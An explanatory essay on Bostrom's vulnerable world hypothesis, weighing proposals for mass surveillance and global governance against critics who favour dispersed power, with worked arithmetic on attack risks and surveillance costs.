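# Can a world of competing powers avoid both mass-destruction weapons for individuals and total surveillance?

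## The dilemma and its terms

Weapons of mass destruction have so far belonged almost entirely to states. A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make, and only nine states have such bombs. Since the 1980s, several writers on technology have asked what would happen if a weapon of similar power needed no rare material and no large organisation. Somebody would use such a weapon if everybody could get it. To stop every possible user in advance, governments would have to watch people so closely that the surveillance could itself become a means of tyranny. Rivalry between powers makes the choice harder because no authority above them could hold them all to the same restrictions.

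### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), illustrated the problem with an alternative history. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind both reactors and bombs. Bostrom imagined that setting one off had required no fissile material, only an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

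In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard sees the danger and wants to keep the discovery secret, but he cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. With Albert Einstein's help, he convinces the American government, which bans nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories but cannot explain the ban in public. Physicists shut out of their field guess at the reason, some correctly, and scientists abroad make the same discovery independently. The government can then try to restrict the materials. Metal is too common to remove. The government can outlaw glass and seize batteries, but glass shards are everywhere and people hide what they have. After several cities are destroyed, the authorities execute people on the spot for possession, pay informants, raid homes and monitor communications continuously. Bostrom calls this the optimistic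 version. In the pessimistic one, order collapses into civil wars fought with nuclear weapons, and the knowledge survives, so anyone who later learns to make sheet glass could use it.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) was surprised to find how little the energy in a nuclear explosion costs. A kilotonne of explosive yield is a little over four trillion joules, or something like $50,000 worth of electricity at wholesale prices. He puts the cost of the American B83 bomb lower still, at about $8,000 per kilotonne. The difficulty of making fissile material, rather than the price of energy, has protected the world, and nobody in 1933 could have counted on that difficulty. The thought experiment shows how little ordinary government could do about an easily made weapon, but it is not evidence that one exists.

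### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. No one has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one. More exactly, it states that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

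Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's 8.2 billion people is about 1.2 billion. As a share of population, that is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thinks that people who distrust state surveillance would still accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

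The semi-anarchic default condition is his description of the world as it is, and it has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, which means monitoring and intercepting people before they commit a crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly condemns. Second, global governance is limited because no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if it harmed them greatly. The anarchy is a matter of degree. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders, but a civilization can survive this as long as murderers cannot kill by the million.

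Such a world can be vulnerable in more than one way. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably bring about devastation. The more destructive the technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create this vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, although a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, would become a much greater threat. If the same effort instead produced a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, Bostrom expects that civilization would fall within a few years.

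In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces, above all on submarines, that could survive an attack and retaliate, so neither could expect to gain by striking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have come through fairly unharmed, and the other side would have been destroyed. Even leaders of ordinary temperament might then have attacked for fear that the other side would strike first.

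Policing addresses only the Type-1 case. It can stop a person with a pathogen, but in the Type-2a case the government that commands the police is the one tempted to attack. Bostrom even suspects that tighter domestic control could make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on effective taxation, conscription and propaganda, though he allows that surveillance might also make arms treaties easier to verify. What a safe first strike calls for is some means of settling disputes between states and holding them to the settlement. (His typology also includes slow harms to which very many people each contribute a little, such as a much worse form of global warming, and plain accidents. Neither involves a choice between armed individuals and total surveillance.)

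### How many attackers?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual group that no punishment would deter. If *N* people have access to a weapon and each would use it with probability *p*, the expected number of users is *N* × *p*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is exactly one in a million and all 8.2 billion people have access, the expected number of users is about 8,200. If only 50,000 specialists have access, the expected number is 0.05, and the chance of at least one user is roughly 5 per cent.

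Whether a 5 per cent chance is tolerable depends on the weapon. With a bomb that destroys one city, a single user among the specialists would cause a horror, but it would take hundreds of users to devastate civilization. A pathogen that kills billions needs only one user, so a 5 per cent chance is appalling.

The example rests on assumptions that might well be false, above all that specialists are as likely to attack as anyone else. Screening could make them less likely to attack, but someone who already wants to kill on that scale has a reason to seek the training and the job. If the true rate among specialists were one in 100,000, the chance of at least one attack would be about 39 per cent; if it were one in ten million, about half of one per cent. The rate for the general population is itself a guess, which Bostrom supports with an argument from the variety of human character but no data.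 The calculation also depends on each decision being independent, although one spectacular attack might inspire others, and on every attempt succeeding. Finally, it holds the number of specialists fixed, although staff come and go and techniques get easier. Bostrom expects that careful screening of laboratory staff could provide a few years after a dangerous discovery to prepare something more lasting.

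Even so, the arithmetic explains why the debate is much more about access than motives. If everyone had the weapon, halving the share of would-be attackers would still leave 4,100 of them. Bostrom estimates that this halving would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. One person might be able to kill a million people, a billion, or everyone, and each order of magnitude seems about as likely as the next. The range from one million deaths to 8.2 billion spans thirteen doublings. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the full number could cause it and half could not, which would be the case about one time in thirteen. Restricting access to 50,000 specialists, by contrast, divides the number of possible users by 164,000.

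### Many powers or one

A multipolar order is a world in which several independent powers compete and none can dictate to the rest. Its opposite is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship, but also a sufficiently powerful machine or even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, including arms races.

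Who rules and how closely people are watched are separate questions. A multipolar world could avoid a singleton and still have total surveillance, if every state monitored its citizens day and night. Such a world would have closed the gap in policing but would remain exposed to a safe first strike. Conversely, a singleton could in principle contain a great variety of independent groups and confine itself to guaranteeing security.

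Competition makes the dilemma harder because each power gains by developing dangerous capabilities and often by spreading them. A power that holds back cannot be sure that its rivals will do the same. When Szilard and Einstein warned Washington that an atomic bomb was possible, the government built one, and many of the scientists justified their part by the fear that Germany would have it first. Powers can also gain money and influence from dual-use technologies, which have both beneficial and harmful uses, by selling equipment, publishing results and supplying allies, while the harm from misuse falls on everyone.

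No common authority can restrict every state. Bostrom points out that if a pathogen could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to be unable to stop its use, and a state might be unable to do so for a good reason, such as a constitutional right to privacy. A mild form of this problem already exists. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess the suitability of staff with access to them, but nobody coordinates such rules globally, so a bad actor can look for a country with laxer ones.

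Past bans support the same conclusion. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg reviews attempts to restrict technologies from margarine to nuclear weapons. He concludes that bans can work when the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong incentives to have it, and when many parties are involved. In the 1990s, for instance, the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, which largely failed because computer code is so portable. An easy weapon derived from a useful technology, in a world of rival governments, would meet all of these conditions for failure. Sandberg's cases are examples rather than a systematic sample,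 and some bans among rivals succeeded. In 1995, states agreed to prohibit blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle. But he adds that none of the bans prevented every violation, which matters a good deal if a single violation could be fatal.

### A short history of the dilemma

K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) raised the problem for nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom and could copy themselves. Drexler was equally afraid that such machines might escape control and that a state might use them against its own people. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the physicist and novelist David Brin approached the problem through surveillance. He argued that cameras would spread regardless of the law, and that liberty would depend on whether citizens could watch the authorities in return.

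Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a wide audience in 2000 with an essay in *Wired* magazine. The Register (2000) reported that his main concern was destructive self-replication arising from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he considered more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction. Cost, complexity and scarce materials had kept those weapons in the hands of governments, but he saw no such barrier around the new technologies. Joy wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of work. Bostrom accepts limited restraint of that kind, for example on cheaper ways of enriching uranium, but thinks a general halt to invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe if it could succeed.

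In 2019 Bostrom mainly made the idea more precise by adding the threshold, the default condition and the typology. Nielsen notes that many earlier authors had discussed the idea, but knows of no in-depth analysis before Bostrom's. Bostrom also describes an uncomfortable general remedy, which combines much stronger global governance with preventive policing that might extend to a monitoring device around everyone's neck.

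The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* accepts the danger but rejects that remedy. The institute, a Californian non-profit that Drexler helped to found, describes two traps. "Small kills all" is the trend of fewer and fewer people being able to cause ever greater destruction. "Civilization suicide" may follow from giving one central power the means to prevent this, because that power's failure or capture would then endanger everybody. Moving from many powers to one would also be dangerous, because several states already have nuclear weapons, and one that expects a world government to take over may strike before it can. On this view, trying to escape the Type-1 danger could set off a Type-2a catastrophe.

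### Two claims to keep apart

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, a technology will arrive that lets small groups cause mass destruction, and only extreme measures could contain it.

As a reason to expect an easy weapon of mass destruction, Sandberg cites what Bostrom has called the technology completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This is plausible over long periods, but it does not establish whether nature permits such a weapon. Nielsen disputes the argument that a truly easy catastrophe would already have happened by chance in the Earth's history. Chance has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, he argues, whereas somebody who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous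 ones. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know fire until they learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, at which point anyone could set much of the surface alight. The example shows that ignorance of a danger is weak evidence of safety, but it does not make any particular danger on Earth more likely.

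Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its extinction near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. This hypothesis and Bostrom's could both be true, since a disaster that killed two billion people and spared the rest would fit both. Nielsen expects a continuum of positions between the two.

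Even someone who is sure that the technology is coming can doubt the claim about containment. How dangerous an invention is depends on the world it enters. Nielsen observes that whether a new pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. Bostrom says that a period of vulnerability ends once protection becomes good enough and reasonably affordable, and he recommends partial steps such as background checks in certain laboratories and a small number of closely monitored suppliers of synthetic DNA. He denies that such steps are a general solution, because secrets leak or other people rediscover them, the ingredients may already be everywhere, and even certain punishment does not deter a person who is willing to die. These objections are strongest for the worst imaginable weapon, one made of glass, metal and a battery, and weaker for one that still takes unusual equipment,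 a skilled team and several months. It is not yet clear whether measures well short of universal surveillance would be enough to contain that second kind of weapon.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. This claim is modest enough that someone who gave the hypothesis a one-in-five chance of being true could accept it. He also holds that the case for stronger policing and global governance strengthens roughly in proportion to the hypothesis's probability, but he leaves open whether that case outweighs the dangers of such measures.

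## The case for strong policing and global governance

Bostrom argues for strong policing and global governance by elimination. He lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. He then argues that the first two, and several more ordinary precautions, would each fail against some technologies that might be invented.

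### Why lesser measures fall short

Bostrom regards secrecy as a stopgap at best. Each scientist who knows a dangerous result can decide alone whether to reveal it, so a leak becomes more likely as more people learn it. If 200 people know it and each has a 1 per cent chance of letting it out in a given year, the chance that it stays secret for the year is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. One person who underestimates the danger is enough to cause a leak, even if nobody is malicious. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. A scientist rejected by one journal can try another or post the paper online. Scientists' argument over whether to withhold research on avian flu may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Bostrom admits that this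 record is biased, because successfully buried secrets would not appear in it. But even if a secret never leaks, someone else can make the same discovery.

Controls on materials work well for plutonium, which few people need, but not for ingredients used throughout the economy. Deterrence fails by definition against the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. One laboratory's caution achieves little if a less careful one later does the same work. A risk assessment reduces the danger only if somebody acts on it, and it can even increase the danger if attackers learn from it where to look.

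Changing motives has a similar weakness. Some weapons would need only one willing user anywhere in the world, so the number of such people would have to fall to zero. Bostrom is more hopeful about states, because there are few of them to persuade. Two nuclear powers that could each safely strike first would be in much less danger if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He favours differential technology development (speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones), but thinks it cannot solve cases where protection remains much harder to build than the weapon.

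That leaves surveillance combined with the power to intervene. Because a government's control over its citizens does not restrain the government itself, he adds governance between states.

The argument depends heavily on the demand for a *general* solution. It shows that each lesser measure fails in some cases, but several of them together might still stop the weapons most likely to appear. If a pathogen took a rare machine, a trained team and months of work to make, supply controls, staff screening and informants would each have a chance to catch it. Surveillance is not a fully general solution either. Bostrom says its success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether observers can tell them from innocent behaviour. He claims only that a state making full use of present technology could plausibly deal with a considerable part of the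 Type-1 range. Police would probably also fail to stop a weapon that anyone could assemble in a minute from household objects.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive preventive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where an unseen guard could watch any inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and with cameras pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station that operates around the clock. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. The few wearers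 who ignore repeated warnings are arrested or otherwise penalized. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The cameras can see what people type and what appears on their screens, so people cannot use encryption to avoid surveillance.

The design has some protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Both AI systems and human overseers monitor everything the officers do. In one variant, the software sends an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the identifiable version only if at least ten vote for further investigation. In another, only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian vocabulary as a reminder of the full range of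 uses such a system could have.

He writes that if the price fell to around US$140 per person per year, the whole world could be under continuous watch for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The world had about 7.7 billion people in 2019, so the bill would have been about $1.08 trillion, and the claim requires a world GDP above $108 trillion. At market exchange rates, GDP was a little under $90 trillion, which puts the bill at about 1.2 per cent. The claim therefore needs GDP at purchasing power parity, a measure that allows for money buying more in poorer countries. On that measure, world GDP was roughly $135 trillion and the bill about 0.8 per cent. With today's 8.2 billion people and a GDP of somewhere near $120 trillion at market rates, $140 each comes to about $1.15 trillion, just under 1 per cent on the stricter measure too. (If the $140 had risen with American inflation since 2019,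 it would be over 1 per cent again.)

The $140 per person is a supposition about future prices, and it matters more than the choice of measure. World GDP per person is now about $14,600 at market rates. If employing an officer cost that much, one officer for every hundred people would use up the entire budget and leave nothing for cameras, so software would have to do nearly all the watching. In a country that produces $1,000 per person, the system would take 14 per cent of national output. Because it must cover every country, rich states would need to pay for poor ones. Bostrom expects that at $140 the system would plausibly save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

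### How accurate it would have to be

If one person in a million would use the weapon, there are about 8,200 would-be attackers worldwide. A system that intercepted 99.9 per cent of them would miss about eight. Civilization could probably survive the loss of eight cities, but a pathogen that kills billions would have to be stopped every time. To keep the chance of even one success below 10 per cent, the probability *q* of intercepting each attacker must satisfy *q*^8,200 > 0.9, so *q* must be about 99.9987 per cent, or no more than one miss in roughly 78,000 attempts. If a new group of the same size tried every year, a 10 per cent annual risk would mean about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success over a decade.

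Such accuracy is more plausible if the weapon takes a long time to make. Suppose an attacker must complete five steps, and the police have an independent 90 per cent chance of noticing each one. The chance of missing all five is 0.1^5, so they catch 99.999 per cent of attackers. If the weapon took only one step, they would catch 90 per cent, and about 820 attacks would succeed. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a trick that hides one step from the cameras may hide the others, and attackers can teach it to each other.

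But the system could also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the population each year, it would flag about 8.2 million innocent people, or a thousand for every real attacker. How bad this would be depends on what an alarm leads to. Imprisoning everyone flagged would be monstrous, but if each alarm led only to a short conversation, the monitoring stations could probably handle the roughly 22,500 alarms a day.

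Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,200 plotters, that would mean 820,000 innocent prisoners and require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01 per cent. He also mentions a policy of imprisoning anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. The ratio would be roughly the same for people just over that threshold, since about 99 in every 100 of them would be innocent.

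The system would have to meet both standards at once, which is harder than meeting either alone. Making an alarm more sensitive usually catches more attackers, but it also causes more false alarms. Engineers would also have very few real attacks from which to learn what preparations look like, at least until several had succeeded.

### Governance above the state, and when to build it

For dangers from states, Bostrom wants an authority that could settle the gravest disputes and enforce the result. If a nuclear first strike were safe for the attacker, this authority could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and inspect as intrusively as necessary to make sure nobody rebuilt them. Or it could keep its own arsenal as insurance against a state that tried. It could also compel a reluctant government to police its own population. It would not need general powers over trade, culture or anything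 else that does not threaten devastation. His hypothesis does not require the authority to be legitimate, and a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be sufficient.

He doubts that waiting for a specific danger to appear would leave enough time to respond. During the Cold War, everyone accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, and the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Treaties take years to negotiate, and a surveillance system takes years to build. If a blog post explained how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon, the world might have only days or hours to respond. One answer is to build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

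Bostrom acknowledges that this creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the police used scrupulously, and only with a warrant, for many years. The cameras would still be hard to remove and available to whoever came to power next. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system can operate, and showing officials only the information they legitimately need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could lower the risk of tyranny if it prevented a worse one begun in panic. That is possible, but it assumes that somebody would otherwise build the worse one.

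None of this is a recommendation. Before discussing policing and governance in detail, he says he will write almost nothing about the downsides, partly because they are already well known, and that his silence does not mean they are weak. He later names some. Despots could protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could leave dissenters nowhere to hide, and a captured world government might never permit an alternative. But he does not weigh them, and he states that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". In practice, he would start with narrower steps, such as tracking key biological equipment and vetting its buyers.

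Bostrom is best understood as arguing that if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, general protection would require strong policing and global governance. Readers have often missed that condition, but one commenter who defends him in a discussion of the essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* reads him slightly too narrowly. The commenter argues that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only in the case of a pathogen that could kill billions after one malicious release. Bostrom also says that a *general* capacity to deal with easy weapons of mass destruction would require worldwide surveillance in real time, and he asks people with influence over policing and global governance to consider that fundamental changes may be the only general protection.

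### A monopoly held by a few states

Some later writers make the case without a worldwide Panopticon. They would keep the weapons from spreading by letting a few states monopolize the technology behind them. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an online essay, applies this to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. It assumes that such an AI could design cheap, offence-dominant weapons, which cost far less to attack with than to defend against. For example, an attacker could release two pandemics at once, while the defender must prepare for every possible combination. Mutual deterrence can restrain two or three powers that hold such weapons, but it breaks down as their number grows. Since the cost of training a given AI system falls quickly, each year of delay means that more people must be policed, and more intrusively.

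The essay concludes that some authority must gain control of advanced AI first and prevent anyone else from doing so. It predicts that the American and Chinese governments will take over the leading laboratories, then restrict access as the superpowers once did with nuclear weapons. Other people could still use advanced AI, for example to develop medicines, but only versions that the authorities had altered or monitored so that they would not help make weapons.

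In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also fear that AI systems that can act as expert hackers and virologists will lower the barriers for rogue actors. But they would rely on deterrence to keep rival states in check, with each state ready to sabotage another's aggressive bid to dominate AI alone. This would preserve several competing powers, although two of them could still agree to exclude everyone else.

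The essay on monopoly claims that most people might still live well even under a handful of dictators. Superintelligence would make goods so abundant that comfort for everyone would cost the rulers a tiny share of their wealth. Only a few of them would have to pay for it, and most people care at least slightly about others. The less generous rulers could not stop the generous ones, who would also have offence-dominant weapons. The essay compares this to North Korea, which deters the far stronger United States with a small nuclear arsenal.

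In a long reply beneath the essay, a respondent disputes its premise about motives. Rulers may have a small wish to help, the respondent argues, but many people also wish to dominate, often more strongly. The respondent sees North Korea as the best argument against the scheme, since its weapons protect the government while its citizens have nothing with which to threaten that government. The same deterrence would protect a cruel member of the ruling group from a kind one. The kind ruler's threat is also hard to believe. North Korea threatens retaliation to save its own regime, whereas this ruler would have to threaten a catastrophe that would kill the people he was trying to protect. The essay's proposed solution relies on the hope that superintelligent systems could make such commitments binding, but these systems do not exist and may not be able to do this.

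*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a later essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), gives a better reason for optimism. It argues that rulers have been cruel mostly because they were insecure, greedy or badly informed. Leopold II of Belgium brutalized the Congo for rubber, and the worst dictatorships killed more people through mismanaged famines than through malice. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would need nobody's labour, fear nobody and get honest advice, and over decades would probably become a better person. The essay puts the chance of good or very good results at 90 to 99 per cent and of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 per cent, but calls these guesses unreliable.

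Even if the psychology is right, it offers little reassurance about a world of competing powers. According to the essay, competition makes rulers worse, and rival governments that feared each other's weapons would be insecure. Bostrom also warns that AI police and robot workers would remove a restraint on rulers, who now depend on their people for work and obedience. He adds that the same machines would weaken the motive for killing, because the ruler would already be safe and could afford to keep everyone in comfort.

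In a comment building on Nielsen's notes, Choussat offers some present-day evidence. Google executives and engineers could ruin many users' lives by revealing what they know about them, yet people in such positions very rarely do. But they have to worry about courts, journalists and competitors, which might not survive a permanent monopoly of force. The claim that most people would live well is therefore possible but poorly supported, because it rests on abundance, which would make it easier for those in power to be kind but wouldn't make them likely to be.

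### Mapping the dangers and counting the enemies

In one of several published replies to Bostrom, *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković objects that the image of drawing inventions from an urn makes invention look random, as if society could only react to whatever comes out. He proposes that researchers map possible technologies, showing which inventions depend on which others, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. They could then mark the dangerous branches before anyone reached them. He compares this to the knowledge of a good mechanic, who does not know every part of a car but understands what the groups of parts do and which tend to fail. He thinks technology can be mapped this way because engineers develop it in steps, each usually building on something established. Existing methods such as patent analysis, expert surveys and computer simulation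 could help researchers build the map.

Ćirković grants that the task might prove too complex, but he puts the burden of proof on those who call it impossible, since experts have wrongly said the same about aircraft and computers. His own example of the atomic bomb shows the difficulty. H. G. Wells described nuclear war in a 1914 novel that helped to inspire Szilard, so he had identified the right branch of technology nineteen years early. But Wells could not have known how hard the bomb would be to make, which is the whole difference between an ordinary nuclear weapon and an easy one. A map precise enough to settle such questions would also be extremely useful to an attacker, so its makers would again face the problem of secrecy.

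Ćirković also recommends work on deradicalization and on limiting totalitarian movements. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant share of the would-be attackers in the apocalyptic residual, much as it does the scientist Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If so, surveillance that drifted towards totalitarianism could produce more of the people it was meant to stop.

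A novel is weak evidence that surveillance radicalizes people, and Ćirković calls for research. A system that stops half of all attackers leaves the number of successful attacks unchanged if it also doubles the number of attackers. One that stops 99.9 per cent would still cut successful attacks by nine-tenths if it multiplied the attackers a hundredfold, from 8,200 to 820,000. Radicalization is therefore a serious objection to mediocre surveillance but a weak one to nearly perfect surveillance. Ćirković presents both of his proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework, and he accepts that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon might be necessary.

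## The case for keeping power and capability dispersed

Critics of Bostrom's remedies defend two easily confused kinds of dispersal. Dispersing power means no single authority rules all the others. Dispersing capability means nearly everybody can get powerful technologies, including ones that could do great harm. A person can want either without the other. For example, no nuclear-armed state rules the rest, but almost nobody thinks every citizen should have a nuclear bomb.

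The Foresight Institute wants power to be dispersed but worries about dispersing capability. It fears that people will soon be able to print dangerous proteins or cells at home, and that desktop machines for atomically precise manufacturing could one day make separating uranium isotopes as easy as 3D printing. Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote a reply to Bostrom, and supporters of open-weight AI (models that anyone can download, run and alter) are much more willing to disperse capability too.

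### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* to the version of Bostrom's paper released that year. Many people in technology were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, aircraft, hacking or financial crashes. Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

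He quotes two people who had looked for one. The technology writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Sandberg plotted an index of weapon lethality, which rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, a nuclear weapon is about as lethal as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

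Kelly's claim is hard to check. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain, killing the other 149 people on board, but an arsonist in a crowded wooden theatre might have killed as many two centuries ago. Cost per death can also mislead, because a thief does not pay the cost of building the weapon, as a commenter on Hanson's post observes.

A flat record would be evidence against a steadily rising danger, but much weaker evidence against a sudden jump like the one in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story. In that story, no one could have predicted the jump from statistics on murder and terrorism up to 1932. Hanson's evidence also ends in 2018, before AI agents could carry out a cyber attack on their own.

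Hanson's second worry is about method. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he fears that very unlikely but terrible scenarios likewise make bad policy. For every such scenario that favours more government there may be another that favours less, and the two are very hard to weigh against each other. He therefore objects to Bostrom's decision to pass over the downsides of surveillance and global governance. He thinks some downsides are not yet known, and that researchers should look for them as hard as they look for new benefits. He isn't hostile to governance itself, and suggests that improving its quality may be the best response to the whole problem.

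### When one failure becomes everyone's

Hanson proposes a downside of his own in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*. He imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live to 83, that person needs about 1,000 safe months in a row. The leaders of powerful institutions can likewise become deluded or stop listening to reason, and some of these episodes end in ruin that nobody intended. When this happens to one power among many, others take its place and resources, but a world government has no others to replace it.

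Suppose any power has one chance in 1,000 of destroying itself in a given year. A sole world government would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Ten independent powers with the same odds would almost never all fail in the same year, and the survivors could take the place of those that failed.

This comparison assumes that a failing power destroys only itself. If each of the ten could destroy all the others too, the annual risk to everyone would be about 1 per cent, and the chance of surviving 1,000 years would fall to roughly one in 22,000. The single government would then be much safer. Hanson recognizes that the risk grows with the number of people who can "push the button", and a commenter asks whether a world government might be the way to reduce that number. So Hanson's argument supports dispersing power only if the ability to destroy the world is not dispersed too.

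Another commenter objects that governments do not change their minds at random. A mad idea has to stay popular for several years before it wins a majority in Congress, so the yearly risk may be much smaller than Hanson's comparison with moods suggests. This is a fair point about ordinary legislation, but it is less reassuring about the authority Bostrom describes, which might have to act within hours.

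Hanson later came to worry more that a world government might last too long. In *Our Likely Future Filter* he argues that the biggest obstacle to humanity's spread to other stars is probably a stable world government that stops colonists from leaving. Even a full nuclear war would leave the Earth hundreds of millions of years to produce another civilization, whereas a government with no rivals might never fall. But in *Beware Competent World Govt* he also says that existing forms of government seem unable to manage a whole world and probably would not last long if they tried. If he is right, a permanent world government is a distant danger, but it gets closer as people get better at governing.

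Another argument against a single authority is that people who suffer under a national government can sometimes leave, but, as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* points out, nobody could "vote with their feet" against a government of the whole world. The institute, an American libertarian think tank, favours globalization and considers open trade and travel compatible with having many separate governments.

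The Foresight Institute is more concerned with who would end up in charge. Any position of power attracts competitors, and the greater the power, the less likely they are to all have good intentions. For example, if 1 per cent of the people able to seek office were would-be tyrants, and these were ten times as likely as the others to seek it, they would make up about 9 per cent of the candidates. Careful selection might keep them out, but people who wanted to control the honest winners would then try to extort them.

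The institute warns that a nuclear state might strike first to prevent a takeover. It thinks that even letting a sudden takeover become plausible could be fatal, well before anyone attempts one. This is a strong argument against a single power imposed by force or surprise, but a weaker one against a narrow authority that the nuclear states built together, with each keeping its weapons until the end.

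A balance of many powers is not guaranteed to last either. The institute's own example is the order that followed the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, which it says lasted for centuries and eventually collapsed. *Singleton*, an online essay on one-world government, argues instead that a single government would improve the world's chances against nuclear war, pandemics and most other large dangers, with the important exception of a stable tyranny.

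### Tabarrok's reply: antidotes

Tabarrok defends what he calls Enlightenment values, meaning political liberty, technological progress and the belief that liberty helps produce progress. He builds on Bostrom's own remark that good enough protection ends a period of vulnerability. Cheap, fast vaccines and good protective equipment, for example, would make an engineered pathogen far less dangerous. Tabarrok calls these protections antidotes and thinks it almost certain that every dangerous technology has at least one. If so, the outcome depends on the order in which dangerous technologies and their antidotes arrive.

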